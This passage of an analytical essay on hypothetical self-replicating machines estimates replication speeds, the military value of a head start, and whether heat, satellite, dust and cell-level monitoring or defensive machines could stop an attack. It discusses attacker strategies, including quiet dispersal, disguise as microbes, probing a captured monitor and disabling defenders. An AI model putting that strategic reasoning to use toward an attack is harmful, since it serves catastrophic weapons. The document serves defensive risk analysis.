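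Binder responded by designing a power supply for rapid growth. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each material, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum, so most of the energy saving has to come from using less material. Ordinary panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. His panel is a plastic film that lies on the ground, weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. Each square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

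Cables, converters and batteries add much more to the energy needed for construction. A system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it with today's processes, or about 3 days if building it took only the thermodynamic minimum. Binder estimated doubling times of between ten days and a month after including the factories that make the parts and the delays between steps.

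This is a limit on the power supply, not a forecast for a whole economy. The light-absorbing material has yet to go into large-scale production, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Binder also left out the robots, vehicles and chips that an economy needs, and he thought their long supply chains might be a tighter limit than energy.

An industry that doubled every two days would have almost no energy left to build factories. Its replication time τ would be 2.9 days, in which a square metre of the film delivers about 10 megajoules. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, that is enough to build 100 grams of new equipment, which is about the weight of the film itself. An industry that doubled once a year could support 18 kg of equipment on the same area.

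### From insects to factories

Fruit flies don't prove that industry could exceed these limits, because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while a factory has to start with ore. Industrial replicators would also have to be able to make every kind of machine in the economy, or at least every kind needed for weapons, whereas a fly only has to make another fly. Davidson and Hadshar suggested that small machines might multiply first and then switch, on instruction, to building larger and more complex ones, but nobody has shown how to do this.

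Algae are a better comparison than flies because they build themselves from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours in good conditions. Binder objected that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power a real economy. Flies and algae didn't evolve to multiply as fast as physics allows, so their doubling times aren't a firm limit on machines.

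Shrinking the equipment is a more direct way to speed up replication. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series argued that most industrial processes run N times faster when the equipment is N times smaller, because parts and tools travel shorter distances. He had estimated that a full-size self-copying machine shop would double in about a year. Running it around the clock, using shorter-lived equipment and shrinking it to a fifth of its size cut his estimate to about five weeks, with shrinking making the biggest difference. Ovens and electric motors don't follow the rule, and a miniature economy would still have to spend time building full-sized products.

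Molecular manufacturing, if it works, would make doubling much faster. Binder concluded that advanced nanotechnology would still need weeks to double the energy supply if it had to store power and send it across a country. If it could do everything locally, he couldn't rule out doubling in several days. The two-day figure is a little faster than the fastest case he left open.

### What a head start is worth

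If two sides start with equal industries and the same doubling time T, a head start of L makes the leader's industry 2^(L/T) times as large as the other's. In Binder's example, a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year makes the leader's industry four times as large. The same lead would make very little difference if industry grew at the pace of today's robot industry, but an enormous difference if it grew as fast as insects reproduce.

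| Lead | Doubling in 6 years | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 30 days | Doubling in 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 30 days | 1.01 | 1.06 | 2 | 33,000 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 2 | about 4,600 | limits reached first |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 4 | about 21 million | limits reached first |

A thousandfold expansion takes ten doublings. That is ten years if each doubling takes a year, or twenty days if each takes two days. The world economy as a whole has room for only about eight doublings. It uses about 18 trillion watts, and Binder's solar power system would cover all the land on Earth by the time it supplied about 330 times that much. Keeping global warming from waste heat below 4°C allows a similar multiple. A small automated sector can double more times, since one that starts at a thousandth of world industry needs ten doublings just to match the rest of the world.

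A state can outproduce its rival and still be unable to defeat it. If the rival starts with ten times as much industry, the leader needs 3.3 doublings to match it. If the rival can offset an attack by spending a tenth as much as the attacker, the leader needs another 3.3 doublings to overwhelm it. If the rival's industry doesn't grow, these 6.6 doublings take almost seven years at one year per doubling, or about two weeks at two days per doubling. Even a state that is outproduced a thousand times over may deter its opponent if it can still retaliate with existing nuclear weapons.

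The notes to Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggest a much lower threshold for military dominance, twice a rival's GDP, because that could mean 30 years of technological advantage. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year doubles in about 30 years. But an economy that doubles by copying its existing factories gets twice as many of today's weapons without the 30 years of technological progress. The lower threshold makes sense only if the leader's research speeds up along with its production.

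### When a rival can catch up

The leader's advantage depends on how long the rival takes to start growing in the same way. If the rival needs a time C to notice what is happening, obtain the technology and begin, the leader's advantage reaches a ratio of 2^(C/T), where T is the doubling time. The ratio then stays constant as long as both sides grow at the same rate. The rival catches up only after the leader runs short of land, materials or capacity to shed waste heat.

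Growth rates can matter more than starting size. Binder compared two countries of equal size whose industries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests all its output and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A latecomer could likewise overtake the leader by consuming less and reinvesting more. This is one reason Binder expected competition to push countries towards reinvesting most of their output.

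If doubling takes about a year, a capable rival should usually have time to respond. Most of the production methods are already in ordinary use, and Binder argued that an automated economy could arise almost anywhere. The leader could keep its advantage for longer if it controlled something the rival couldn't replace, such as the AI systems or the supply of chips.

If replicators double every two days, the first builder would have about 33,000 times as many as a rival that started 30 days later. The rival would almost certainly need more than 30 days to design its own replicator. Stealing one could be much quicker, because a machine that copies itself carries or can obtain everything needed to make more. If the rival obtained a working replicator and its instructions within four days, the first builder would have only four times as many.

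## Would an attack be detected in time?

Freitas suggested detecting replicators mainly by watching for the heat they give off or by sending out microscopic monitors to inspect living cells one at a time. Heat sensors are now much more sensitive than he assumed, but they would still give almost no warning of a fast attack. Monitors that visited every cell once a year could find even a fast attack while the replicators weighed less than a milligram in total. However, the monitors would have to be able to recognise a replicator, which would be very hard if it resembled a natural microbe.

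### The Earth's heat budget

Freitas's detection threshold of 4°C is nearly three times the warming the world had reached by 2025. The average temperature that year was 1.43 ± 0.13°C above the pre-industrial level, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate 2025* (2026). Keeping the Earth 4°C warmer takes about 13.5 watts of waste heat per square metre.

Climate scientists now track much smaller flows of heat. Satellites measure the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat it radiates, while thousands of drifting floats measure ocean temperature. The Earth absorbs more energy than it sheds. UNSW (2025), an Australian university, reports that this imbalance rose from about 0.6 watts per square metre in the mid-2000s to about 1.3 in recent years. Pan, Cheng and Abraham (2026), in *Ocean Heat Content Sets Another Record in 2025*, estimate that the top 2,000 metres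 of the ocean gained (23 ± 8) × 10²¹ joules in 2025. That margin of error equals about 0.5 watts per square metre over the whole Earth.

One watt per square metre worldwide comes to about 5 × 10¹⁴ watts. If building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, replicators emitting this much heat would add 5 million kg to their mass every second. Their total mass would be about half a million tonnes if the replication time τ is 100 seconds, and about 50 million tonnes if τ is 10,000 seconds.

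Better sensors gain very little time against exponential growth. The replicators' heat output rises from 1 watt per square metre to 13.5 in 2.6τ, which is about four minutes if τ is 100 seconds and seven hours if it is 10,000. It takes far longer to get a clear result from the measurements. *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026) compares the rate of ocean heat gain measured by Argo floats with the satellite record. The floats showed a significant drop in this rate in 2015–16 that the satellites did not, and the differences start to shrink only when the researchers average the data over 36 months.

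A patient attacker could limit the replicators' waste heat to 1 watt per square metre, and they could still burn all living things in about 14 months. Detecting the extra heat would take three years of averaging measurements, but people would notice the missing forests well before then.

Scientists can also measure a change without knowing what caused it. Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues (2025), in *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades*, report that the imbalance reached 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023, twice what climate models predicted, and that the reason for the discrepancy is "not well known". Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the Earth reflecting less sunlight. Dark, solar-powered replicators would also reduce reflection, so their early growth could be mistaken for another poorly understood part of climate change. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over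 the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) finds that the recent trend far exceeds natural variability before industrialisation, but that comparison uses 25 years of satellite data.

This monitoring may also become less reliable. Mauritsen and colleagues warn that the present satellites are reaching the end of their lives. Their successor, Libera, is due to launch in 2027 and will probably be the only instrument of its kind in orbit within a decade. If it failed, the record would have a gap.

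### Hot spots

Replicators concentrated in one place would be easier to detect than a slight warming of the whole planet. Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance from geostationary satellites to look for fast-growing hot spots. The closest existing equivalent is a satellite system for finding wildfires.

The satellite images that firefighters now use often miss fires smaller than a soccer field, according to Google Research. A new system, FireSat, can detect fires as small as five metres by five. Google's *Three new satellites join the fight against wildfires* reports that a pilot satellite has already spotted small, low-intensity fires that existing satellites could not see. Three more satellites joined it in 2026, and HeliOps reported that fire agencies would start receiving operational data in the last quarter of that year.

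A patch of ground that size at 800 K, roughly the temperature of a modest fire, radiates about 600 kilowatts. With a τ of 100 seconds and 100 megajoules per kilogram, 600 grams of replicators would produce that much heat. By this measure, FireSat could detect a far smaller mass of replicators than monitoring the global heat budget could.

However, the satellite constellation doesn't observe each region often enough to catch fast replicators. The three new satellites will pass over each fire-prone region at least twice a day, according to their builder, Muon Space, and the full constellation should do so every 20 minutes. For the fastest replicators, 20 minutes is 12τ, long enough for 600 grams to become more than 90 tonnes. If τ is 10,000 seconds, the population grows by only 13 per cent in 20 minutes, and the satellites would have many chances to detect it.

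Replicators also don't have to run as hot as a fire. If they released 10 watts of heat per square metre over a square kilometre, their total output would be about 17 times that of the small fire, but they would warm the ground by less than 2°C. Muon Space notes that fire satellites already have to distinguish fires from industrial heat and sunlit surfaces. A patch of forest 2°C warmer than its surroundings would be much harder to pick out than a fire.

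### The seabed and the air

Freitas gave separate thresholds for replicators that multiply outside the living world. For the seabed, he assumed that a 1°C temperature change across the bottom 100 metres of water would be clearly visible. Maintaining that difference by conduction through still water would take 0.005 watts per square metre, or about 2 × 10¹² watts over the entire seabed. With a τ of 1,000 seconds, 2 × 10⁷ kg of replicators would produce that much heat, after using only about a billionth of the carbon available to them.

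That threshold is too low because seawater moves, and moving water carries heat away much faster than conduction does. Freitas put the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior at 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times the flow he expected instruments to notice. By his method, this heat alone would create a 10°C difference across the bottom 100 metres of water, but no such difference exists. Replicators would have to release more heat than the Earth's interior does to produce even a 1°C difference, so there would have to be more than 2 × 10⁸ kg of them.

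The correction shortens the warning by only about 40 minutes, the time the population takes to grow tenfold. A bigger problem is that few instruments are in the right place. The float measurements in *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* stop at a depth of about 1,850 metres, and most of the seabed is deeper than that.

The first warning of an attack in the air would be a loss of sunlight. Freitas thought instruments could detect dimming of 1 per cent. From there, airborne replicators with his replication time τ of 2,750 seconds would need 4.6τ, or about 3.5 hours, to reach what he treated as complete opacity. His stated range of sunlight implies longer replication times, which would extend this to between 5 and 19 hours, and nights would extend it further.

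Dust monitors might give an earlier warning. Monitors in computer-chip factories can measure as few as 10 particles per cubic metre, and Freitas calculated that there would be about 500 million replicators per cubic metre at full opacity. An outdoor monitor that could detect replicators at 10 per cubic metre would give more than 13 hours' warning, even with his original τ. But quiet country air contains about 20 million dust particles per cubic metre, so dust would still outnumber the replicators by four to one when they had dimmed the sun by 1 per cent. A monitor would therefore need to recognise individual machines, because counting particles would detect them too late.

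### Inspecting every cell

Freitas proposed doing this kind of recognition inside living things. He estimated that Earth has 3 × 10²⁶ cells, excluding bacteria. If a monitor takes 100 seconds to enter and examine a cell, visiting every cell once a year would require 10²¹ monitors, which together would make 10¹⁹ inspections a second.

A fleet of 10²¹ monitors, each about a micron across, would have a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half that of an Olympic swimming pool. At ten trillionths of a watt each, they would use 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.05 per cent of the primary energy people use, which is about 620 × 10¹⁸ joules a year according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Reveals 2025 Sets New Ocean Heat Content Record* (2026). Nobody can build such a monitor, and making that many would probably require mature molecular manufacturing.

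The scheme works well against exponential growth because every new replicator is another chance of discovery. Suppose that monitors visit each cell every T seconds and always recognise a replicator, and that each replicator sits in a different cell. Each replicator then has a 1/T chance of being found in any given second. Adding up these chances as the population grows to N gives an expected number of discoveries of about Nτ/T, which reaches one when N = T/τ.

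A year is about 32 million seconds, so with a τ of 100 seconds the monitors first detect a replicator when there are around 320,000 of them. There is a 37 per cent chance that the monitors will have found nothing by then, but this drops below 1 per cent within another three minutes. The table gives results for several replication times, each starting from a single replicator.

| Replication time τ | Replicators at first expected discovery | Time since release |
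|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 320,000 | 21 minutes |
| 10,000 seconds | 3,200 | 22 hours |
| 1 day | 365 | 6 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 75 days |

Replicators that crowd together would be harder to find. A typical cell contains enough carbon for about a million of the smallest replicators, so a colony might use up each cell before moving to the next. A single visit would then find about a million replicators or none. This would delay the first expected discovery until there were about 3 × 10¹¹ replicators, but together they would still weigh only about half a milligram.

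Much rarer inspections would still be useful against fast replicators. Inspecting each cell once a century instead of once a year would need only a hundredth as many monitors and would delay the first discovery by 4.6τ, or less than eight minutes if τ is 100 seconds.

Monitoring could be much denser in the places that matter most, such as the human body. Freitas imagined 10¹¹ monitors, with a combined volume of a tenth of a cubic centimetre, checking every cell in the body once a day. They would find the first machine from a one-milligram infestation in about a thousandth of a second. He also calculated that a milligram of hostile machines would take about 60 years to kill someone, assuming they did so by drilling through a tenth of the body's tissue. Machines that did more targeted damage could kill much faster, so early detection may matter more than his figure suggests.

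### False alarms

Monitors also need an extremely low false-alarm rate. If they made 10¹⁹ inspections a second and raised a false alarm once in every 10¹⁵, they would produce 10,000 false alarms a second. With 320,000 replicators present, they would find one about every 100 seconds, so defenders would receive about a million false alarms for each real one.

A second test could remove most of the false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed only one in a billion, 10,000 false alarms a second would fall to about one a day. But this holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A rare microbe that resembles a replicator closely enough to trigger the first test may well trigger the second.

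The defender could instead ignore single alarms and watch for an increase. If the number of false alarms stayed constant, real alarms would equal them once there were about 3 × 10¹¹ replicators. This would happen about 23 minutes after the first expected discovery if τ were 100 seconds, when the replicators would still weigh very little, but about two years after it if τ were 30 days. False alarms therefore delay the detection of slow replicators much more than that of fast ones. In practice, the number of false alarms would also vary, because natural microbes multiply too. A plankton bloom that often set off false alarms would look like the start of an attack.

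### Thin dispersal and disguise

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, raised both problems after translating the Lifeboat Foundation's plan for an active shield into Russian. In a post on the foundation's website, he argued that an attacker could add a phase before Freitas's build and destroy phases. The replicators would first spread quietly through the ground, water and air, multiplying slowly and staying as far apart as possible. He thought a concentration of one per cubic metre would make them unrecognisable. They would then multiply quickly, everywhere at once, while producing other machines to attack the defences.

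One replicator in every cubic metre of sea and air would total about 6 × 10¹⁸. At the smallest size Freitas considered, they would together weigh about 10 kg. If they then switched to a τ of 100 seconds, they could grow in about 34 minutes to 7 million tonnes, the mass at which their heat would reach the 4°C limit. A defender who hadn't found them during the quiet phase would have very little time left.

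Low concentration alone wouldn't hide the replicators from monitors that sampled everywhere, though. The chance of finding one by random inspection depends on how many exist and how often each one meets a monitor, not on how far apart they are. With a τ of 30 days, a single replicator's descendants would take about three and a half years to reach one per cubic metre. If monitors visited every possible hiding place once a year and recognised everything they met, they could expect their first discovery after 75 days. Even with 10,000 false alarms a second, real alarms would become as frequent as false ones more than a year before the replicators reached that concentration, as long as the false-alarm rate stayed steady.

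However, the monitors Freitas described would enter only the cells of plants, animals and other complex organisms, so they would miss a replicator drifting in seawater or sitting in soil or rock. He also recommended a direct count of machines on land, at sea and in the air, but didn't calculate what it would cost.

Inspecting every bacterium on Earth once a year, at 100 seconds each, would take more than 10²⁵ monitors and about 160 trillion watts, roughly eight times as much energy as people use. This assumes the estimate Freitas used of about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria, or more than 16,000 for every cell in his scheme. Inspecting only the tenth or so that don't live deep underground would reduce the energy needed to nearly as much as people use, and inspecting those once a century would cut it by another factor of 100. That might be feasible, but slow replicators would gain the most time from the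 longer gaps. With a τ of 30 days, the first expected discovery would come after about seven months instead of 75 days.

Disguise is a more serious problem than incomplete coverage. Turchin observed that natural organisms also reproduce, move and give off heat, and that replicators might at some stage be fully biological, with their instructions stored in DNA. Freitas thought that replicators made from minerals should be easy to distinguish from microbes and inert particles of rock. This is plausible for a machine made of sapphire, but it doesn't help a defender recognise a modified bacterium among the trillion or so natural ones in a cubic metre of seawater.

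Random misses do little to weaken the sampling scheme. If monitors overlooked 999 out of every 1,000 replicators at random, the population would have to grow a thousand times larger before the first discovery, and that growth would take 6.9τ. But if the monitors can't distinguish a particular design from a harmless cell, they will miss every copy, however many inspections they make. An attacker who obtained a monitor could find such a design by testing candidates against it.

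### How well people detect living pathogens

Public health agencies face a milder version of this problem when they look for new viruses in sewage. Sequencing the genetic material in wastewater can show which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 are circulating in a region and give early warning of new ones. But according to *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025), the usual methods compare each sequence with a reference genome, so they may systematically miss variants that differ greatly from it. They also typically need one to two hours of computing per sample.

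Researchers are trying to find suspicious sequences without comparing them to a reference. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes an AI model trained on genetic material from mixed samples. The model predicts each sequence piece by piece, and a simple detector flags those it predicts badly. In an early test on 5,000 sequences from each of several sources, this method clearly separated random, mouse and human sequences from the kind of data the model was trained on.

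The test was far easier than finding a disguised pathogen, because an engineered organism might consist almost entirely of familiar sequences that are dangerous in combination. Even a perfect result on 5,000 ordinary sequences would show only that the false-alarm rate was probably below one in 1,700. The cell-monitoring scheme would produce 10,000 false alarms a second even at a rate more than 500 billion times lower than that.

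Coverage is also much thinner than Freitas had in mind. Sewage contains what people and their households shed, so testing it reveals little about forests, farmland or the open sea. Wastewater testing may be enough to detect a human epidemic that spreads over weeks, but a replicator that lived on trees could multiply for a long time without leaving a trace in a city's sewage.

### Finding the attackers before release

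A defender might do better to look for the people preparing an attack, but Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that current monitoring techniques would not detect the development of nanotechnology weapons. Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons programmes partly because these need large facilities, some visible from space. For nanotechnology weapons, they would have to watch small laboratories where a few people use general-purpose equipment, and verify at the molecular level what those people made, which the paper calls "a daunting challenge".

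Peterson and colleagues accept that growing surveillance has made it harder for terrorists to hide a weapons programme. But they point out that it hasn't stopped the illegal drug trade, which is much larger than such a programme would need to be and could help to pay for one through its hidden money channels. They suggest a decentralised network of automatic monitors that would reveal information to people only when it met criteria agreed in advance. Such a network could look for signs of an attack long before any replicator was released, but somebody would first have to work out what those signs are.

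## Could defensive machines destroy replicators faster than they multiply?

Freitas thought defender machines could stop an attack, because disabling an attacker should take much less time than the attacker needs to copy itself. If he was right, a modest stock of defenders could hold back a far larger mass of attackers.

Calculations suggest that defensive machines could destroy replicators faster than they multiply if the defenders were already in place, found their targets within seconds and met no resistance. The number of defenders required rises steeply if any of these assumptions fails. The defenders would also have to be ready before anyone built the weapon, even though they would probably be harder to design than the weapon itself.

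### How many defenders would it take?

The destruction time is the average time one defender needs to find and disable one attacker. If it is 10 seconds, a thousand defenders disable a hundred attackers a second. If the attackers' replication time τ is 1,000 seconds, 100,000 attackers add a hundred new ones a second, so a thousand defenders can keep the number of attackers constant.

Freitas stated this as a general condition. Defenders that don't copy themselves can hold an attack constant if:

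defenders' mass ≥ (destruction time / τ) × attackers' mass

In the example, the defenders need only 1 per cent of the attackers' mass, assuming the machines on both sides weigh about the same.

The balance is unstable, so a small difference in the number of defenders can change the outcome. With 10 per cent more defenders than the condition requires, the attackers are eliminated after 2.4τ, or 40 minutes in this example, whereas with 10 per cent fewer, their number doubles in that time.

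Delay hurts the defence much more. If the defenders start a time D after detection, the attackers have multiplied by e^(D/τ), and the defenders' mass must be larger by the same factor. The table starts from 20,000 tonnes of attackers (2 × 10⁷ kg), the mass at which Freitas thought instruments would detect replicators on the seabed. The last two rows include the heat limit at a surface temperature of 300 K, with an energy requirement E of 100 megajoules per kilogram.

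| Delay after detection | Attackers | Defenders needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 730,000 tonnes | 7,300 tonnes |
| 2 hours | 27 million tonnes | 270,000 tonnes |
| 2.8 hours | 520 million tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes |
| 5 hours | 4.6 billion tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes |

Moving water makes the seabed threshold at least ten times too low, so the values in the first three rows should be at least ten times larger. The number of defenders in the last two rows would stay the same.

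### Why the requirement stops growing

Without the heat limit, a five-hour delay would produce more than a trillion tonnes of attackers, about twice the mass of carbon in all living things. They reach the heat limit after 2.8 hours. From then on, they can add only P/E kilograms a second, where P is the power the Earth can shed at the chosen temperature. The number of attackers no longer affects how fast they multiply, so the defenders' mass needs to be only:

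destruction time × P / E

At 300 K, P is about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, so the result is about 5.2 million tonnes. Spread over all the land on Earth, that is 35 milligrams per square metre. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building the stock would take as much energy as people now use in a little over seven hours.

Further delay still lengthens the clean-up, because the defender has to remove the existing attackers. A defender with twice the holding mass reduces their number as fast as it had been growing, so each extra hour of delay adds about an hour to the clean-up.

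The 300 K figure is also the attacker's choice. If the attacker let all land heat almost to the boiling point of water, the ground could shed about twice as much power, and the defender would need about 11 million tonnes.

More efficient attackers would be harder to contain. If E were 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the defenders would need a thousand times as much mass, or 5.2 billion tonnes. The heat limit would then offer little protection, because with a τ of 1,000 seconds the attackers would reach it only after converting nearly all living carbon.

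If the defenders took as little energy per kilogram to build as the replicators, the larger stock would take no more energy than the smaller one. But if each kilogram of defender still took 100 megajoules, building the stock would use about as much energy as the world consumes in ten months. Defending with older technology would therefore be a serious disadvantage.

Freitas argued that heat from the defence wouldn't matter much, because disabling a machine should take far less energy than building one. That seems right if the defence can disable the machine quickly, but it may not hold if the defence has to search for a long time first.

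### Searching for the last attackers

The destruction time is the least well supported number in the calculation. Freitas wrote that it is usually much shorter than τ, but he cited no defender for which this had been worked out. If disabling an attacker inside a cell took 100 seconds instead of 10, as long as he allowed for inspecting the cell, every defender figure in the table would be ten times larger.

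The destruction time also rises as attackers become scarce, because defenders spend longer searching for them. When attackers are rare, defenders can stop them from increasing only if each attacker meets a defender, on average, before it can copy itself. That requires a minimum density of defenders, however few attackers there are.

The density is very high for the living world as a whole. Suppose attackers with a τ of 1,000 seconds could be in any of the 3 × 10²⁶ cells that Freitas wanted to monitor. Visiting every cell once in that time, at 100 seconds a visit, would take 3 × 10²⁵ monitors. They would weigh about 60 million tonnes and use about 15 times as much power as humanity does. His annual inspections could detect such an attack but not suppress it.

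The defenders would therefore have to gather at the site of the attack. Holding an outbreak steady would take only about 40 tonnes of monitors if it were confined to 100 square kilometres of average land. Containing the attackers early is thus much more valuable than deploying a large force after they have spread.

Eliminating the attackers takes longer than stopping their numbers from growing. If the destruction time stayed at 10 seconds, twice the force needed to hold the population steady would eliminate it in 0.69τ, or 12 minutes. If the defenders instead had to search at random, and found each attacker in half a replication time on average, the population would shrink by a factor of e in each τ. At that rate, reducing 20,000 tonnes of micron-sized machines to a single survivor would take about 50τ, or 14 hours. If the defenders then left, the survivor's descendants could restore the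 original mass in another 14 hours.

### Attackers that fight back

Freitas's condition leaves out attacks on the defenders. If each attacker can disable one defender every 1,000 seconds while it keeps copying itself, and τ and the destruction time are the same as before, about one defender is needed for every 10 attackers, rather than one for every 100. If each attacker can disable a defender in 10 seconds, the defenders need to be about as numerous as the attackers. After a one-hour delay, matching their number would take 730,000 tonnes of defenders instead of 7,300.

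An attacker would have good reason to design for this. In his post for the Lifeboat Foundation, Turchin expected hostile replicators to suppress the defences first, as HIV suppresses the immune system and some computer viruses disable antivirus software. Fighting would require extra equipment, which would probably lengthen τ. But the attackers could also build specialised fighters that don't copy themselves, much as a defender would.

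The holding condition stops being useful once the attackers enter the destroy phase. They are no longer multiplying, so even one defender would meet the condition. The outcome then depends on how much damage the attackers do before the defenders remove them. A force just large enough to hold a growing population would need about one τ to clear it after it stopped growing. If the attackers could do their damage faster than that, the defence would need a larger force, even if the smaller one had held them until then.

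### Three advantages and a mismatch

Freitas gave three reasons to expect defenders to do well during the build phase, assuming that both sides have equally good technology.

The defender can make overwhelming numbers of machines and position them in advance. Its machines can also be more efficient, because they only have to attack, while the attackers have to copy themselves and avoid destruction at the same time. Freitas called the third advantage leverage, meaning that wrecking a complex machine usually takes less material, energy, time and skill than building one, just as a small bomb can destroy a large bomb factory.

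Leverage is the reason for expecting the destruction time to be shorter than τ. The argument is good for two machines in an empty space, but inside a forest or a human body the defenders also have to avoid wrecking the complex living things around their targets. Attackers are usually said to have the advantage because they only have to destroy, while defenders have to preserve. Finney found it ironic that Freitas had reversed this argument, and pointed out that his defenders were now free to lay waste to an infested area if necessary.

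Freitas acknowledged that once the destroy phase begins, only defences prepared in advance are fully effective. The attackers no longer use any resources for reproduction, and they gain an advantage because killing an organism is easier than growing one.

Finney objected mainly to the assumption that attackers and defenders would have equal technology. Freitas's defensive machines could enter every cell on Earth and recognise an intruder, while his attacking machines used energy less efficiently than green plants. Finney thought such a defence would be among the most sophisticated applications of nanotechnology imaginable. He wrote that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone had designed and deployed it.

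Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper, agreed with Finney. Bradbury disagreed strongly, arguing that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots, so a defence didn't have to wait for cell-inspecting machines. He later explained that he was thinking mainly of accidental releases, which usually start at a single point. His argument works for a crude replicator that escapes from a laboratory, but not for attackers that spread out quietly before they multiply.

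Finney was right that Freitas had compared an advanced defence with a primitive attack, but a primitive attack may not need an advanced defence. Inspection, heat and chemicals might be enough to stop machines that could live only on asphalt. The mismatch matters most for omnivorous, stealthy replicators, which would themselves be very hard to build.

### The shield has to come first

Even if a mature defence can beat a mature attack, there may be a period, as Drexler warned, when only the attack exists. Turchin argued that the shield must always stay technically ahead of the replicators. He compared the problem to missile defence, where intercontinental missiles had existed for decades without a global system to stop them, because such a system is much harder to build and to agree on politically.

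Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on existential risks, raised a similar worry in a mailing-list message in 1997. He tended to agree with Drexler that a stable world with advanced nanotechnology was possible, but feared that there might be no way for civilisation to survive the transition to it.

In 2006 Freitas proposed encouraging responsible groups to develop defences quickly while slowing down everyone else, so that the defenders would have a head start. He argued that a general ban would hold back the people building defences more than those building weapons. His proposal makes sense if the head start is long enough to design and deploy the defences. Nobody can say how long that would take, and factories that could produce the defensive machines might also be able to produce the weapons.

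The shield would also have to cover nearly the whole Earth. Turchin thought a shield would be useless if any part of the Earth lay outside it, because replicators could multiply there until nothing could stop them. If 1 per cent of the land's living matter were outside the shield, it would contain enough energy to build about 1.6 billion tonnes of attackers at 100 megajoules per kilogram, about 300 times the mass of the 5.2-million-tonne defence. If the attackers didn't resist and each took 10 seconds to disable, the defenders could still destroy them in less than an hour once the two forces met. If the attackers fought on equal terms, the defenders would lose.

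### A net across the sky

Freitas worked out one defence in detail, against airborne replicators that live on carbon dioxide and sunlight. Finney doubted that anyone could build such a replicator, but the case is still a useful test of the holding argument because Freitas gave figures for both the replicators and the defence.

Freitas's defensive machines would pull a net through the entire atmosphere. Its carbon fibres would be a nanometre thick, and the 460-nanometre gaps between them would be small enough to catch the smallest replicator he considered workable. A net covering the Earth would weigh about 4,400 tonnes. The micron-sized machines carrying it would bring the total to 88,000 tonnes, or 88 kg at each of a million launch sites, roughly one per town. They would fly above the replicators, spread the net and descend at 10 centimetres a second, reaching the ground after about 24 hours.

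The net's 24-hour sweep would finish too late to prevent darkness, because Freitas allows only 3.5 hours of warning. If growth stayed exponential for the whole sweep, a population of replicators with his τ of 2,750 seconds would grow by a factor of about 44 trillion.

The replicators can't keep multiplying exponentially, because they shade one another. Once there are enough of them to shade the whole Earth, they add only one more such layer, about 370 million tonnes, every 46 minutes. By the end of the sweep they would have produced about 28 layers, or 10 billion tonnes. That much dust would be very harmful to breathe, but the defensive machines would have only a finite amount to collect.

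Freitas gave each defender a bag that could hold its share of one layer. He calculated that a defender could hold about 28 layers by turning its whole section of net into a bag, and he presented this as spare capacity for dense clouds of replicators. By his own figures, however, the first sweep would need all of it. At the weaker sunlight levels in his range, the replicators would take longer to copy themselves, and the load would fall to between 8 and 20 layers, even though the solar-powered net would also descend more slowly. Both the replicators and the defenders would slow down at night.

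Linear growth therefore gives the first sweep a chance, but it doesn't help the second, because exponential growth resumes once the net has cleared enough replicators to let the light through. The survivors could then increase 44-trillion-fold before the next daily sweep ended, so the population would shrink from one day to the next only if each sweep missed fewer than one replicator in 44 trillion.

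Freitas's figures show how hard it would be to remove every replicator from the air. He estimated that about a billionth of them would be inside the breathing tubes of insects, with more in the lungs of birds and people, and he called for animals passing through the net to be quarantined or inspected. If a sweep missed only the replicators inside insects, and those returned to the air, they could multiply enough to darken the sky again in about 13 hours.

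Sweeping more often would help much more than using a net that misses fewer replicators. If a net passed every 46 minutes, the survivors would grow 2.7-fold between passes, so each pass would need to catch only 63 per cent of them. That would take about 31 nets, weighing 2.8 million tonnes in total. The machines' solar collectors would block up to about 15 per cent of sunlight, which plants could probably tolerate for a few days.

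Freitas also suggested a faster filter, with 10,000 times as much mesh moving at a hundredth of the speed, which could process the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. The mesh alone would weigh 44 million tonnes and contain enough carbon to cover the Earth with about 110 sheets of graphene, each of which absorbs about 2.3 per cent of light. If the mesh hung in the air, it could block much of the sunlight it was supposed to restore. Filters on the ground would avoid this, but would have to draw in air from every altitude.

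Nets could therefore defeat airborne replicators after a period of darkness if the defender had dozens ready and kept using them. A single net at each site, the defence whose cost Freitas estimated, probably wouldn't be enough.

### Stockpiles or self-replicating defenders?

Freitas wanted defensive machines that can't copy themselves, so that the defence wouldn't release another replicator into the environment. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2006) recalled debating this with him. In Freitas's plan, the defending side would detect the hostile machines, choose a design that could destroy them and have factories mass-produce it. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, an essay Kurzweil published the same year, quotes Freitas as saying that good surveillance and factories positioned in advance should be enough.

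Kurzweil agreed that this could work at first. But he expected hostile machines to become more varied and intelligent, until only defenders that multiplied on the spot could keep up. He noted that the immune system had evolved the same ability.

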